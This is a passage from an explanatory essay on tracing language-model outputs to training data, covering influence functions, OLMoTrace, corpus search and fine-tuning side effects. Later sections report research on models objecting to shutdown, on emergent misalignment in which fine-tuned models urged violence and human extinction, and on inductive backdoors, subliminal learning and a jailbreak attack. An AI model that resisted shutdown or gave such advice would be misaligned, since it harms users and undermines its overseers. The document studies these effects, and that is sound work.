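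However, that would be a big extrapolation. Nautiyal tested the tool only on a low-compute form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The overhead also rose between the two models, and Nautiyal couldn't establish why. On a model small enough to retrain hundreds of times, Traceprop's scores were as accurate as LogIX's. On a model with 160 million parameters, the test was too noisy to tell the methods apart. Nautiyal also planted faults and wrong labels in the data, and the attribution scores were no better for finding them than simpler measures such as the size of the gradient.

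Recording gradients during training also changes what the scores mean, because each gradient comes from the moment when the model saw the example, as in TracIn, rather than from the finished model. This could be an advantage if an example's effect depends on when the model sees it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that, in three Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, texts that were hard to predict accounted for a larger share of the total contribution in the middle of pretraining than at the beginning or end.

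Someone has to decide before training starts to record the gradients, so a critic who finds a strange output in an existing model can't go back and record them.

### Faster software

A program can sometimes store a gradient in fewer numbers without losing accuracy. The gradient for one layer is a sum over the tokens in a text, and each term is the outer product of two lists, the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, the full gradient has 25 million numbers. The lists for a text of 500 tokens have only 500 × 10,000 = 5 million, and a program can calculate dot products between gradients directly from them. For texts of more than 2,500 tokens, the full gradient is smaller than the lists.

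*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a software library that estimates which form is more efficient for each layer and calculation. On average it was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, and it could handle models with up to 110 billion parameters on four Nvidia H200 processors. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), one of its competitors, is designed mainly to store gradients on disk and spread the work over many machines. It also includes the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, so more people can now try several methods on the same output.

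The speed tests of dattri-LLM used only 512 texts each, so they show that a very large model fits in memory but not that anyone has scored its whole training set. If a library cut OLMo's 25 years by a factor of 3.2, almost eight years would remain. Liu and colleagues tested accuracy on models with up to 7 billion parameters by leaving out one text at a time and repeating the training. On GPT-2, their best method's scores correlated at 0.845 with the actual changes, slightly above MAGIC's 0.833. Keeping fewer numbers per layer made the scores faster to calculate but less accurate. The training in this test was a short extra stage of 16 steps on 512 texts. One text matters far more among 512 than among billions, so its effect is easier to predict.

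### Scoring fewer documents

Engineers can also reduce the computation by scoring only a small part of the corpus. Ruis and colleagues scored a random sample of 5 million documents for two of Cohere's models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. A sample of that size would cover 0.16% of OLMo's documents. If the tourist board's page about the Ostrey Bridge and its four copies were in OLMo's training set, the chance that the sample included any of them would be less than 1%.

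A sample can still show what kind of document matters. Ruis and colleagues compared factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. A document that influenced the model's working on one slope problem usually had a similar influence on the others. Many of the top documents explained the procedure or contained code for it, but the answer almost never appeared in them. The factual questions mostly depended on different documents from one another. The researchers conclude that finding the most influential documents for a factual question in a sample depends more on chance. Sampling is therefore less reliable for factual outputs, such as the wrong year for the bridge.

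Another way to narrow the search is to score only documents that share distinctive words with the output. This would probably find the tourist board's page, but it could miss a text that influenced the model through its theme or reasoning. Grosse and colleagues tried such a filter and warn that it introduces a significant bias.

A third option is to score only the post-training data, which for OLMo is 1.7 million documents, about 0.05% of the total. At Heo and colleagues' speed, one B200 would need about five days, and the compressed gradients would take up less than 200 gigabytes (plus 481 gigabytes for matrices that all the examples share). In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) processed 939,343 post-training examples in about an hour on eight H100s by using only the last four blocks of the network and ignoring curvature.

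In one study, researchers looked for harmless-looking examples that make a model less safe. Using gradient similarity as a shortcut, they removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, then trained models on the rest. This cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack that gets models to comply with harmful requests, by up to 22%. It also worked better than having a language model judge which examples to remove.

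The same shortcut is less convincing as an explanation of a single output. Reddy and colleagues also tested it on two models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, checking whether the insecure examples scored higher than similar secure ones. In a randomly chosen pair, the insecure example scored higher 86.5% of the time for one model but only 60.4% for the other, compared with 50% by chance. Using only the last four blocks may also miss the most abstract patterns, which Grosse and colleagues found in the middle layers of their models. Reddy and colleagues saw little benefit from using six or eight blocks, but they tested this only on mathematics problems.

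Scoring only the post-training data can't show what the model learned earlier. For example, post-training may have taught a model to answer questions about dates confidently, while the wrong date it gives came from pretraining. Grosse and colleagues scored only pretraining data, so their results concern how a model became able to give a response, but not why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another.

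### How influence is spread

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (Grosse et al., 2023) was the first study to apply influence functions to large language models. The largest models in earlier work had 300 million parameters, while the models in this study had between 810 million and 52 billion. Using EK-FAC and calculating each training gradient once for dozens of queries made this feasible. Most of the experiments searched at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, still only a fraction of the corpus.

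Grosse and colleagues asked whether a typical answer comes from a handful of texts or from many. The highest influence scores roughly followed a power law, in which very influential sequences are rare but not as rare as in a bell curve. For the queries they tested on the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence. They call this a crude measure because it ignores negative scores, and suspect it understates the concentration.

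For the eight queries Anthropic plotted, no single training sequence came close to explaining an answer. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by e, or about 2.7. No sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1, which would raise the probability by about a tenth. A long answer is one of so many possible answers that its probability is tiny to begin with. If that probability were one in ten trillion, or about e⁻³⁰, it would take 300 sequences with scores of 0.1 to account for the answer. Anthropic found that a small fraction of the data has most of the influence, but that the influence is "still diffuse".

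The influential texts also changed with the size of the model. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest, the top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is reluctant to part from its crew, and another influential sequence was about a man close to death in a desert. The researchers also translated the query into Korean and Turkish. In larger models, the English sequences that had influenced the original query had more influence on the translations.

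This makes it harder to find the sources of a large model's behaviour by searching for similar wording. But the trend may differ for facts, since the influential passages in Chang and colleagues' study stated the fact more often as the models grew. In Ruis and colleagues' study, however, the smaller model's top documents contained the answer for 55% of questions, against 30% for the larger model. They compared only two models on 40 questions each, and only 16 of the questions were the same.

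Grosse and colleagues' examples should be read with some caution. The researchers set aside sequences whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, but they don't know whether such scores are errors or real effects. Selecting partly by apparent relevance makes the remaining examples seem more meaningful. They also found that a sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A page that begins "In 1931" and only then mentions the Ostrey Bridge might therefore score near zero for a question that names the bridge and asks for the year.

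### Does size make the model the right thing to criticise?

Offert and Phan argue that dataset critique becomes less tractable as datasets grow by orders of magnitude. Their example is LAION, a collection of captioned web images that they say critics can manage only with an image retrieval system. The retrieval system for LAION runs on CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and texts as embeddings in a shared space. The best-known critique of a LAION dataset used this system to find its evidence. What a critic finds this way depends on which images and texts CLIP represents as similar. Offert and Phan conclude that dataset critique "has, or will soon, run out of steam" and that the model must become the object of critique.

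They are right that nobody can read these datasets in full, but many questions don't require it. A random sample of 1,000 documents can estimate how common something is to within about three percentage points, whether the corpus has a million documents or three billion. Sampling fails for rare things, such as five pages about a bridge, but a critic can search text for exact words without depending on a model's judgement. Even LAION's images have captions to search, and Taylor and colleagues counted words in them to show whom an aesthetic filter favoured. The objection about CLIP is strongest when the critic is looking for something in the images that the captions don't mention.

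Showing that the data caused an output is harder, and much of the difficulty is the amount of computing required. With more computing power, critics could score the whole corpus, keep the full gradients and calculate curvature more accurately, but that alone would not fix the influence function. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to approximation errors and incomplete training, but also to the definition of influence functions, because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour. With unlimited computing power, critics could instead retrain the model without each document in turn and measure the change in behaviour directly.

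With unlimited computing, a critic could calculate the exact influence of each of the 3.16 billion documents, though most of the results would probably be close to zero. If influence is spread in OLMo as it was in Grosse and colleagues' model, reading the most influential 1%, about 32 million documents, at ten seconds each would take ten years without a break and still leave between 48% and 88% of the positive influence unexamined. This part of Offert and Phan's argument would therefore hold even with unlimited computing, because the limit is how much a person can read and understand.

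The limit affects some outputs more than others. Ruis and colleagues found that single documents usually had more influence on factual answers than on mathematical reasoning, relative to how much information the answer contained. A wrong date for an obscure bridge might come from five pages, but a model's reply about being shut down probably draws on so many stories and arguments that no short list would adequately explain it.

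A critic can still explain an output like that by a category of data. If computing were free, someone could remove every story in which a machine pleads for its life, retrain the model and see whether it still objects to being shut down. People can understand the result without reading every story, just as Roland and So could measure the effect of half a billion words of fiction. But someone has to decide which of the 3.16 billion documents belong in the category, and in practice a classifier or another language model would do most of the sorting. Offert and Phan's point about CLIP applies to that step too, so the critic would need to check samples of both the removed and the remaining documents by hand.

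## Searching a whole corpus for matches to an output

Searching billions of documents for matches to an output takes much less computation than estimating their influence on it, but a search shows only what is in the data and how closely it resembles the output. In April 2025, Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that takes an answer from one of its fully open models and finds the parts that occur word for word in the training data. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data, in an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on a machine without graphics processors.

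*OLMoTrace* rules out influence functions because they require too much computation, and instead assumes that documents sharing wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. The tool doesn't test this assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the tool as a way to retrieve text the model may have memorised, rather than as attribution in the sense of influence functions.

At launch, OLMoTrace covered OLMo 2 32B, OLMo 2 13B and the smaller OLMoE (Liu, *Going beyond open data*, 2025). Ai2 extended it to the next generation of models in November 2025 (*Olmo 3*, 2025). It could work for any model, but whoever runs it needs the complete training data.

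### From an answer to a ranked list of documents

OLMoTrace works in five steps:

1. It finds every span of the answer that occurs in the training data and isn't part of a longer matching span. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence, or start or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the rarest spans, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' test, keeps 23.
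3. It fetches up to ten documents for each span, choosing ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and extracts from the same document into one entry.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25 and colours each one by its relevance.

OLMoTrace keeps the rarest spans, and it measures a span's rarity by multiplying together the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data. Its developers first tried keeping the longest spans. Switching to the rarest raised the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant from 57% to 64%.

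BM25, the keyword ranking described earlier, here takes the user's prompt plus the model's answer as its query. With common settings, a query word that occurs f times in a document of average length adds this much to the document's score:

rarity of the word × 2.5f / (f + 1.5)

A word's rarity is multiplied by 1 if it occurs once on a page, 1.43 if it occurs twice and 2.17 if it occurs ten times, so a page can't reach the top just by repeating a word. Longer documents score lower for the same number of occurrences. If only a few of the retrieved pages mention the Ostrey Bridge, they will probably rank above pages that share only a stock phrase with the answer. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by the project's technical lead, reports that people found BM25's rankings about as relevant as those of neural embeddings, which would have required graphics processors.

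To test the results, the developers collected 98 conversations and had an expert rate the top five documents for each from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page on heart attacks would get 0, a page on cancer in general 1, a page on a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and a page on a breast cancer symptom 3. The developers then had the language model GPT-4o do the rating instead. Its scores correlated at 0.73 with the expert's, and the developers used GPT-4o's scores to tune the tool.

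In the final version, GPT-4o gave the first document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. More than a third of the first documents scored below 2, which means they were about a different or broader topic, or didn't contain enough information. New conversations might score lower, because the developers tuned the tool to these ratings. The ratings measure only whether a document is on topic, so a high score is not evidence that it affected the answer.

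### Why one lookup finds the longest match

An answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 spans. *Navigating the Ocean* calculates that looking up each one separately would take 97 million disk reads, or about 20 minutes. The search engine described in *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) makes a faster method possible. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there.

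Suppose the whole corpus is "The bridge opened in 1934. The tunnel opened in 1931." Ignoring punctuation, it has ten words, so there are ten places to start reading. Sorting them, with numbers before letters, gives this list:

| Place in the list | Starts at word | Text from there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1931 |
| 2 | 5 | 1934 the tunnel opened in 1931 |
| 3 | 2 | bridge opened in 1934 the tunnel … |
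| 4 | 9 | in 1931 |
| 5 | 4 | in 1934 the tunnel … |
| 6 | 8 | opened in 1931 |
| 7 | 3 | opened in 1934 the tunnel … |
| 8 | 1 | the bridge opened in 1934 … |
| 9 | 6 | the tunnel opened in 1931 |
| 10 | 7 | tunnel opened in 1931 |

The suffix array is the middle column: 10, 5, 2, 9, 4, 8, 3, 1, 6, 7. All the texts that begin with the same phrase are next to each other, so the two that begin with "opened in" are in places 6 and 7. To count a phrase, the program finds the first and last of these places. It starts in the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Even with hundreds of billions of tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

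Suppose a model answers "The bridge opened in 1931". The program looks up the whole sentence and doesn't find it, but the search ends where the sentence would belong in sorted order, between places 7 and 8. The text at place 7 shares no opening words with the sentence, while the text at place 8 shares "the bridge opened in". This must be the longest match that starts at "the", because any text with a longer match would sort between places 7 and 8, and they are adjacent.

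OLMoTrace does this from every word of the answer at the same time. In the example, starting from "bridge" gives "bridge opened in", which is part of the match already found, so the program discards it. Starting from "opened" gives "opened in 1931", which it keeps at this stage. If OLMoTrace ultimately kept both remaining spans, "The bridge opened in" and "opened in 1931", it would merge them because they overlap. It would then highlight the whole sentence "The bridge opened in 1931", which is false and appears nowhere in the corpus. Liu warns that a highlight can combine pieces from different documents. Clicking on the highlight shows which document contains each piece.

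The main resource this method needs is storage. The index takes seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo 2 32B's training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index that needs about 7% as much space as a suffix array, but each search has to reconstruct the parts that the index leaves out.

### How to read a match

In an example from the OLMoTrace paper, OLMo writes that "the space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace finds ten documents that contain these words. These matches prove that the wording is in the training data, but they don't show how common it is, because the tool fetches at most ten documents for any span.

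To find out whether the statement is true, a reader has to open the documents and judge the sources. Most of the pretraining documents include the original web address. The paper notes that some sources are unreliable and that words can mislead out of context. If the model had written "The Ostrey Bridge opened to traffic in 1931", the tourist board's page and its four copies would have produced an equally convincing highlight.

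The ten documents also don't show why OLMo gave the right date for the Space Needle. Many other pages presumably state the same fact in different words, and OLMo might have learned it from those. The paper warns against treating matches as causes of an answer, or as evidence or citations for it. Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3 promises that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why", which is more than this warning allows.

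A second example concerns arithmetic. OLMo correctly solved a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, and one step was to calculate the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10:

10! / (4! (10 − 4)!) = 210

OLMoTrace found this calculation word for word in the post-training data. Liu writes that the model "could have easily learned it through memorization". It may also have learned the general method from other calculations, as Ruis and colleagues' results on mathematical questions suggest. Asking the model for similar calculations that a search doesn't find in the data would help test this. If it got these right too, it could have done this one without memorising it.

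In the most persuasive case, from the launch post, OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found post-training examples that gave the August date. Text from 2022 or earlier is unlikely to give a model's cutoff as August 2023, so the date has few other likely sources. Ai2 removed statements about cutoff dates from the 32B model's post-training data, but Liu doesn't report whether that model still gave the August date. Because the two models also differ in size, a proper test would retrain the 13B model without those examples.

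### Matches that explain nothing

Some matches are just common phrases. In an example from *Navigating the Ocean*, a model writes that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy", but the matching document may use the phrase about someone else. OLMoTrace ranks documents by relevance partly to place such matches lower in the list.

Ranking doesn't help if none of the matches are relevant. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes asking the 32B Think model for a conference biography of himself. The biography falsely claimed that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which came from a page about a different person. Willison found nothing relevant in any of the highlighted documents.

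The way OLMoTrace selects spans may contribute to this. It multiplies the frequencies of the words in a span, which favours long spans even when their words are ordinary. If the eight words in that phrase have an average frequency of one in a thousand, the product is 10⁻²⁴. For a two-word name whose words each occur once in a million, it is 10⁻¹², so the tool would rank the stock phrase as rarer than the name. It also keeps a fixed share of spans, even if they are uninformative, so an answer with no useful matches still gets highlights.

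A critic with a specific question can avoid this by searching infini-gram directly for the name and the disputed fact together. Its web interface can find documents that contain several terms, even if the terms are far apart.

### What exact wording misses

If an exact search of the whole corpus finds nothing, that wording isn't there, but the same content might be there in other words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) reports that a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens contains "olympics gold medalist" 838 times and "olympic gold medalist", without the "s", 95,816 times. A critic who searched only for the first would miss more than 99% of these mentions.

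SoftMatcha 2 also finds phrases in which some words are different, missing or added. It represents each word by a list of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar lists. The program builds versions of the query one word at a time and drops any beginning that doesn't occur in the corpus. Trying every combination would take too long, since a ten-word query with 20 possible substitutes for each word has about ten trillion versions. In a test with 400 queries, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds.

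Yoneda and colleagues used it to look for benchmark questions in training data, since a model that has already seen the questions may get an inflated score. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its ten-token sequences had a match. Exact search flagged 338 of 2,564 questions, and soft search flagged 36 more. The researchers read all 36 and confirmed 29. One question asked for two numbers with a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, and the corpus contained almost the same question with a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution.

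Exact search had therefore missed fairly few of the known cases. Soft search also misses some, because it replaces single words and can't match "U.S." with "United States", let alone a completely rewritten sentence. Missing paraphrases can matter. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study in which outside researchers used Olmo 3's training data to show that paraphrased benchmark questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is.

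Soft search also makes it harder to trace a wrong fact. It treats "silver medalist" as a close match for "gold medalist", and it matches different numbers closely enough to find the question about 139 and 19. A search for the false sentence that the Ostrey Bridge opened in 1931 would probably also return pages with the correct year, and a critic would have to separate those by hand from pages with the wrong one.

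Translations are even harder to find. An exact search for an English sentence can't find a Korean page with the same meaning, yet Grosse and colleagues found that text in one language can influence a large model's answers in another. Exact search also fails if the model combined facts from two pages, as in the earlier example of the bridge and the flood, because neither page contains the model's sentence.

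### Searching by meaning

Embedding search can find some matches that exact search misses. It returns the passages whose embeddings are closest in direction to the output's embedding. A passage doesn't need to share any words with the output, so the search may find a paraphrase, or a translation if the embedding network has learned both languages.

But the results are less precise. Yoneda and colleagues say this kind of search measures "coarse topic similarity" and ignores word order. A page that gives the correct year for the Ostrey Bridge could easily rank above one that gives the wrong year, because both are about the same event. The search also has no clear equivalent of finding nothing, so the critic has to decide whether the nearest passage is close enough to matter.

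The same method works for images. OpenAI trained CLIP, the model behind the LAION search tool, on about 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP converts both into lists of 512 numbers, so a critic can type a word and retrieve the images whose lists are closest to the word's list.

Offert and Phan object that the critic sees the data through another model's measure of similarity. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of male and female executives, but CLIP associates "CEO" mainly with men in suits. A search for "CEO" would put the men first, and a critic who looked only at the top 100 results would wrongly blame the dataset for the imbalance. The 2021 audit of LAION, which used a CLIP-based search tool, is less vulnerable to this objection where it claims only that certain images are in the data, because anyone can check what those images show. Claims about how common something is need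 a random sample, or a count that doesn't depend on CLIP.

The problem is worse when the generator also relies on CLIP. Offert and Phan explain that DALL·E 2 used it to connect prompts with pictures. If DALL·E 2 generates only men for "CEO" and a CLIP search of some image collection also returns only men, the agreement might come from CLIP rather than from the collection's images. Repeating the search with an unrelated embedding model, or searching the captions, would help distinguish these explanations.

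### A model with search built in

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs designed to be easier to explain. For each part of an answer, the model shows which words of the prompt mattered, which concepts it used and which training passages are most similar. The concept scores come directly from the model's calculations, but the passages come from an embedding search, because the researchers considered the inverse Hessian, which is used to estimate influence, "intractable" at their scale. Heo and colleagues' compressed approximation suggests that estimating influence would be possible, but it would take a great deal of computation and be far slower than a search.

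The researchers split about 1.5 trillion tokens of training data into 11 billion passages and converted each into 1,024 numbers. They compressed each list of numbers from 4,096 bytes to 64, which brought the index down to 808 gigabytes, small enough for a single hard drive. To save time, a search first finds the groups of passages closest to the query and looks only inside those.

The passage embeddings come from a separate model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding. For each part of an answer, the system averages Steerling's internal numbers, and a small extra network translates the result into Qwen's embedding space. Which passages count as similar therefore depends on Qwen and the translation as well as on Steerling, much as a search of LAION depends on CLIP.

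Madsen and colleagues tested the index by searching for 1,000 passages already in it, and the top ten results included the passage itself 96.8% of the time. This shows that compression does little damage, but it doesn't test the translation step or whether the passages retrieved for an answer affected that answer. The researchers call their method "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account".

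They suggest using the system to diagnose a bad output, look up similar training data, and correct the model without retraining by turning a concept up or down. A successful correction is evidence that the concept affects the output. It does not show whether the retrieved passages taught the model that concept, because the correction does not change the training data.

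## Behaviour that reading the training data does not reveal

A critic who could search the complete training set and read everything relevant would still find some of the model's outputs surprising, because a model can learn something that none of its training examples contains. Most of the evidence for this comes from fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small dataset. They can read the whole dataset and compare the model before and after the extra training.

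### Insecure code and harmful advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. None of the examples warned the user about the flaws, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. The researchers then asked the models about subjects unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, which Paulo and colleagues later produced with bad career advice.

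A programmer who read the 6,000 examples would notice the flaws and expect the model to write insecure code. But the examples aren't about electricity, crime or the future of humanity, so a search for the source of these answers would find nothing relevant.

Other researchers have produced the effect with data that contains no harmful advice or faulty code. Woodruff (2025) used data expressing unpopular tastes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from this dataset, in which the model answers a question about music by saying it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos.

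The strength of the effect is hard to estimate. Most studies ask about fifty questions or fewer, sometimes under ten, and have another model grade the answers. Domingues and colleagues warn that the measured rate of bad answers depends on the questions, the grader and the cutoff for what counts as bad. Fine-tuning can also make a model less competent in general, which can look like misalignment.

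Their own test has 3,202 items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. It leaves out items on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so a model trained on insecure code gets no requests for malware. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the bad answers caused the effect, rather than the subjects alone, although the researchers trained each model only once.

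Models that misbehaved at almost the same overall rate could do so in quite different ways. Domingues and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice gave directly harmful recommendations. A critic who correctly suspects that a dataset will do broad damage may therefore still look for the wrong kind of damage.

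Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the model already represents a malicious character and fine-tuning strengthens it. Others attribute the behaviour to the intent the data implies, since a person who hands over insecure code without a warning may well be malicious. A third group attributes it to the training process. Domingues and colleagues say nobody can yet test these accounts against one another, because the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training methods.

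### Old bird names

In a second study from 2025, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to act as if it lived in the 19th century. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, count six datasets in that study that had unexpected effects, including one of city names. One effect was a pro-Israel slant.

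Every example with an old bird name fits two rules, "use old names for birds" and "answer like someone from the 19th century". A careful reader would see that the names were old and predict that the model would learn the first rule. But the examples can't show which rule it will learn, because the two differ only on questions that aren't in the dataset, such as what year it is.

Chance may also affect a model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues found that some of their own datasets did not produce the same effect when they repeated the fine-tuning, and they note that Betley and colleagues had observed this too. In those cases, even someone who understood the dataset perfectly could not predict from it what a particular model will do.

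### Number lists that pass on a preference

In these examples, a reader can at least see that something is odd about the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an effect, which they called subliminal learning, where there may be nothing odd to see. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, repeated the experiment on small open models in four steps:

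1. They gave a model a standing instruction such as "You love cats", which made it the "teacher".
2. The teacher wrote lists of numbers, and a filter removed anything that referred to cats.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the teacher's responses, without the instruction.
4. They asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

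The student named cats more often than the original model did. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "845, 778, 982" as an example of the numbers and "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as a possible reply from a student. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student derive from the same model. The same lists might therefore pass on a love of cats to one model but not to another. To predict the result, a critic who has read the lists would also need to know which model wrote them and which model will learn from them.

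Blank and colleagues explain this by looking at activations, the numbers that a model computes internally on the way to its output. They measure how the instruction changes them:

v = average activations with "You love cats" − average activations with a neutral instruction

The list of differences, v, is a steering vector. Adding it to the activations of a model without the instruction makes the model behave somewhat as if it had the instruction.

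Adding v, the direction that represents cats, to the teacher's activations changes the probabilities of numbers as well as words about cats. Suppose it raises the probability that 7 follows a certain number from 10% to 10.3%. Even a reader who knew the normal rate would need about 40,000 occurrences of that number to distinguish the change from chance. But v slightly alters many other probabilities, and fine-tuning trains the student to match all of them. The student can do this by shifting its activations in the direction of v, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, the direction that represents cats has different effects on numbers, so matching the teacher's numbers need not produce a shift towards cats.

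The experiments support this explanation. As fine-tuning went on, the change in the student's activations became more closely aligned with v. When the researchers removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the student's shift along the direction it had learned removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

The explanation also accounts for preferences that don't transfer. Across 16 animals, the success of subliminal learning correlated at 0.75 with how well v alone could make the original model favour the animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, v never had this effect, and the students did not acquire the preference either.

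It's less clear how often subliminal learning happens outside such experiments. Blank and colleagues observed it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, and not when they trained all the parameters. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

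It is also unclear exactly what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the teachers in studies of preferences always liked the thing in question, so the student may learn only the concept of an owl, for example, and not the teacher's liking for owls. Testing a teacher that hated owls would help to settle this. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student sometimes picks up a related trait instead of the teacher's own. For example, the student may come to favour a different colour from the one in the teacher's instruction.

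### A phrase learned without examples

A model can also learn a pattern from text that a critic would have no reason to connect with that pattern. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studies English phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Misra and Mahowald found 2,448 of these phrases in a corpus of 100 million words, in about 0.02% of the utterances. They removed all of these phrases, repeated other text to keep the corpus the same size, and trained new models from scratch.

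The test used 2,027 phrases of this kind that were not in the corpus. A model got a phrase right only if it scored the correct version, such as "a beautiful five days", above four faulty ones, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would succeed (½)⁴ = 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and models trained without any examples of the construction still got 47%. The second group even gave low scores to "a blue five pencils", which follows the same pattern but sounds wrong to people.

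The filter might have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald tested how much that could matter. In one experiment they changed 300 of the phrases to the order "a five beautiful days", and in another to "five beautiful a days", leaving the rest as they were. The results hardly changed, though the models should have done better on the scrambled order and worse on the real one if 300 overlooked examples could teach a word order. They also trained models on a corpus in which every such phrase had the order "five beautiful a days". These models got only 37% right on that order and 43% on the real English order, which they had not seen. The rest of the corpus must therefore contain something that favours the English order.

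To find out what, the researchers removed related constructions as well. Phrases such as "a few days" also combine "a" with a plural noun, and sentences such as "6 months is a long time" treat a plural as a single unit. Together they occur 62,744 times in the corpus. Without them, the models rated the unseen phrases 36.5% less likely on average. Removing a larger amount of random text had less effect. Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine" look more like the unseen phrases, but removing them made almost no difference.

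Misra and Mahowald showed that a model trained on a corpus filtered to remove phrases like "a beautiful five days" still learned them from related phrases like "a few days". A critic who searched that corpus would find no examples and might wrongly conclude that the model had not learned the construction from data. Misra and Mahowald could trace the source because they understood enough grammar to guess which constructions were related. It would be much harder to make such guesses about, say, a model's attitude to being shut down.

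Sindlinger and colleagues review similar studies. Patil and colleagues (2024) filtered several other grammatical patterns out of 83 million words of Wikipedia and also concluded that models learn from indirect evidence. However, when Oba and colleagues (2024) put invented words into the training text, the models learned from direct examples, of the form "[word] loves herself", but not from indirect ones such as "[word] helping the child loves herself".

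Models may also learn facts indirectly. Christoph and colleagues (2025) found that models could recall some facts even though no text in the corpus seemed to mention both parts of the fact together. They suggest the models used related facts or gave an answer that was likely anyway.

### Testing expert readers

These cases might be rare, and the researchers who report them already know what effect the data has. Ye and colleagues tested whether people can predict such effects. They used an automated search to collect 6,575 small datasets, each of which makes a model show one of eight behaviours more often, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or speaking as if from the 19th century. An AI judge rated many of the datasets as natural as real post-training data. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

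Twenty-five machine-learning researchers then looked at some of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours they thought each one would produce. Four failed an attention check and were excluded, which left 168 predictions about 64 datasets. Participants saw ten examples from each dataset and could open all 150 or so, which they did in about a third of trials.

After the study, Ye and colleagues found that many datasets produced more than one of the behaviours. They then counted a prediction as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset produced, which raised the success rate of random guessing to 50%. The table also gives results under the original scoring, which accepts only the behaviour the dataset was meant to produce. The second row is calculated from their figures.

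| Who predicted | Correct, counting any behaviour the dataset produced | Correct, counting only the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
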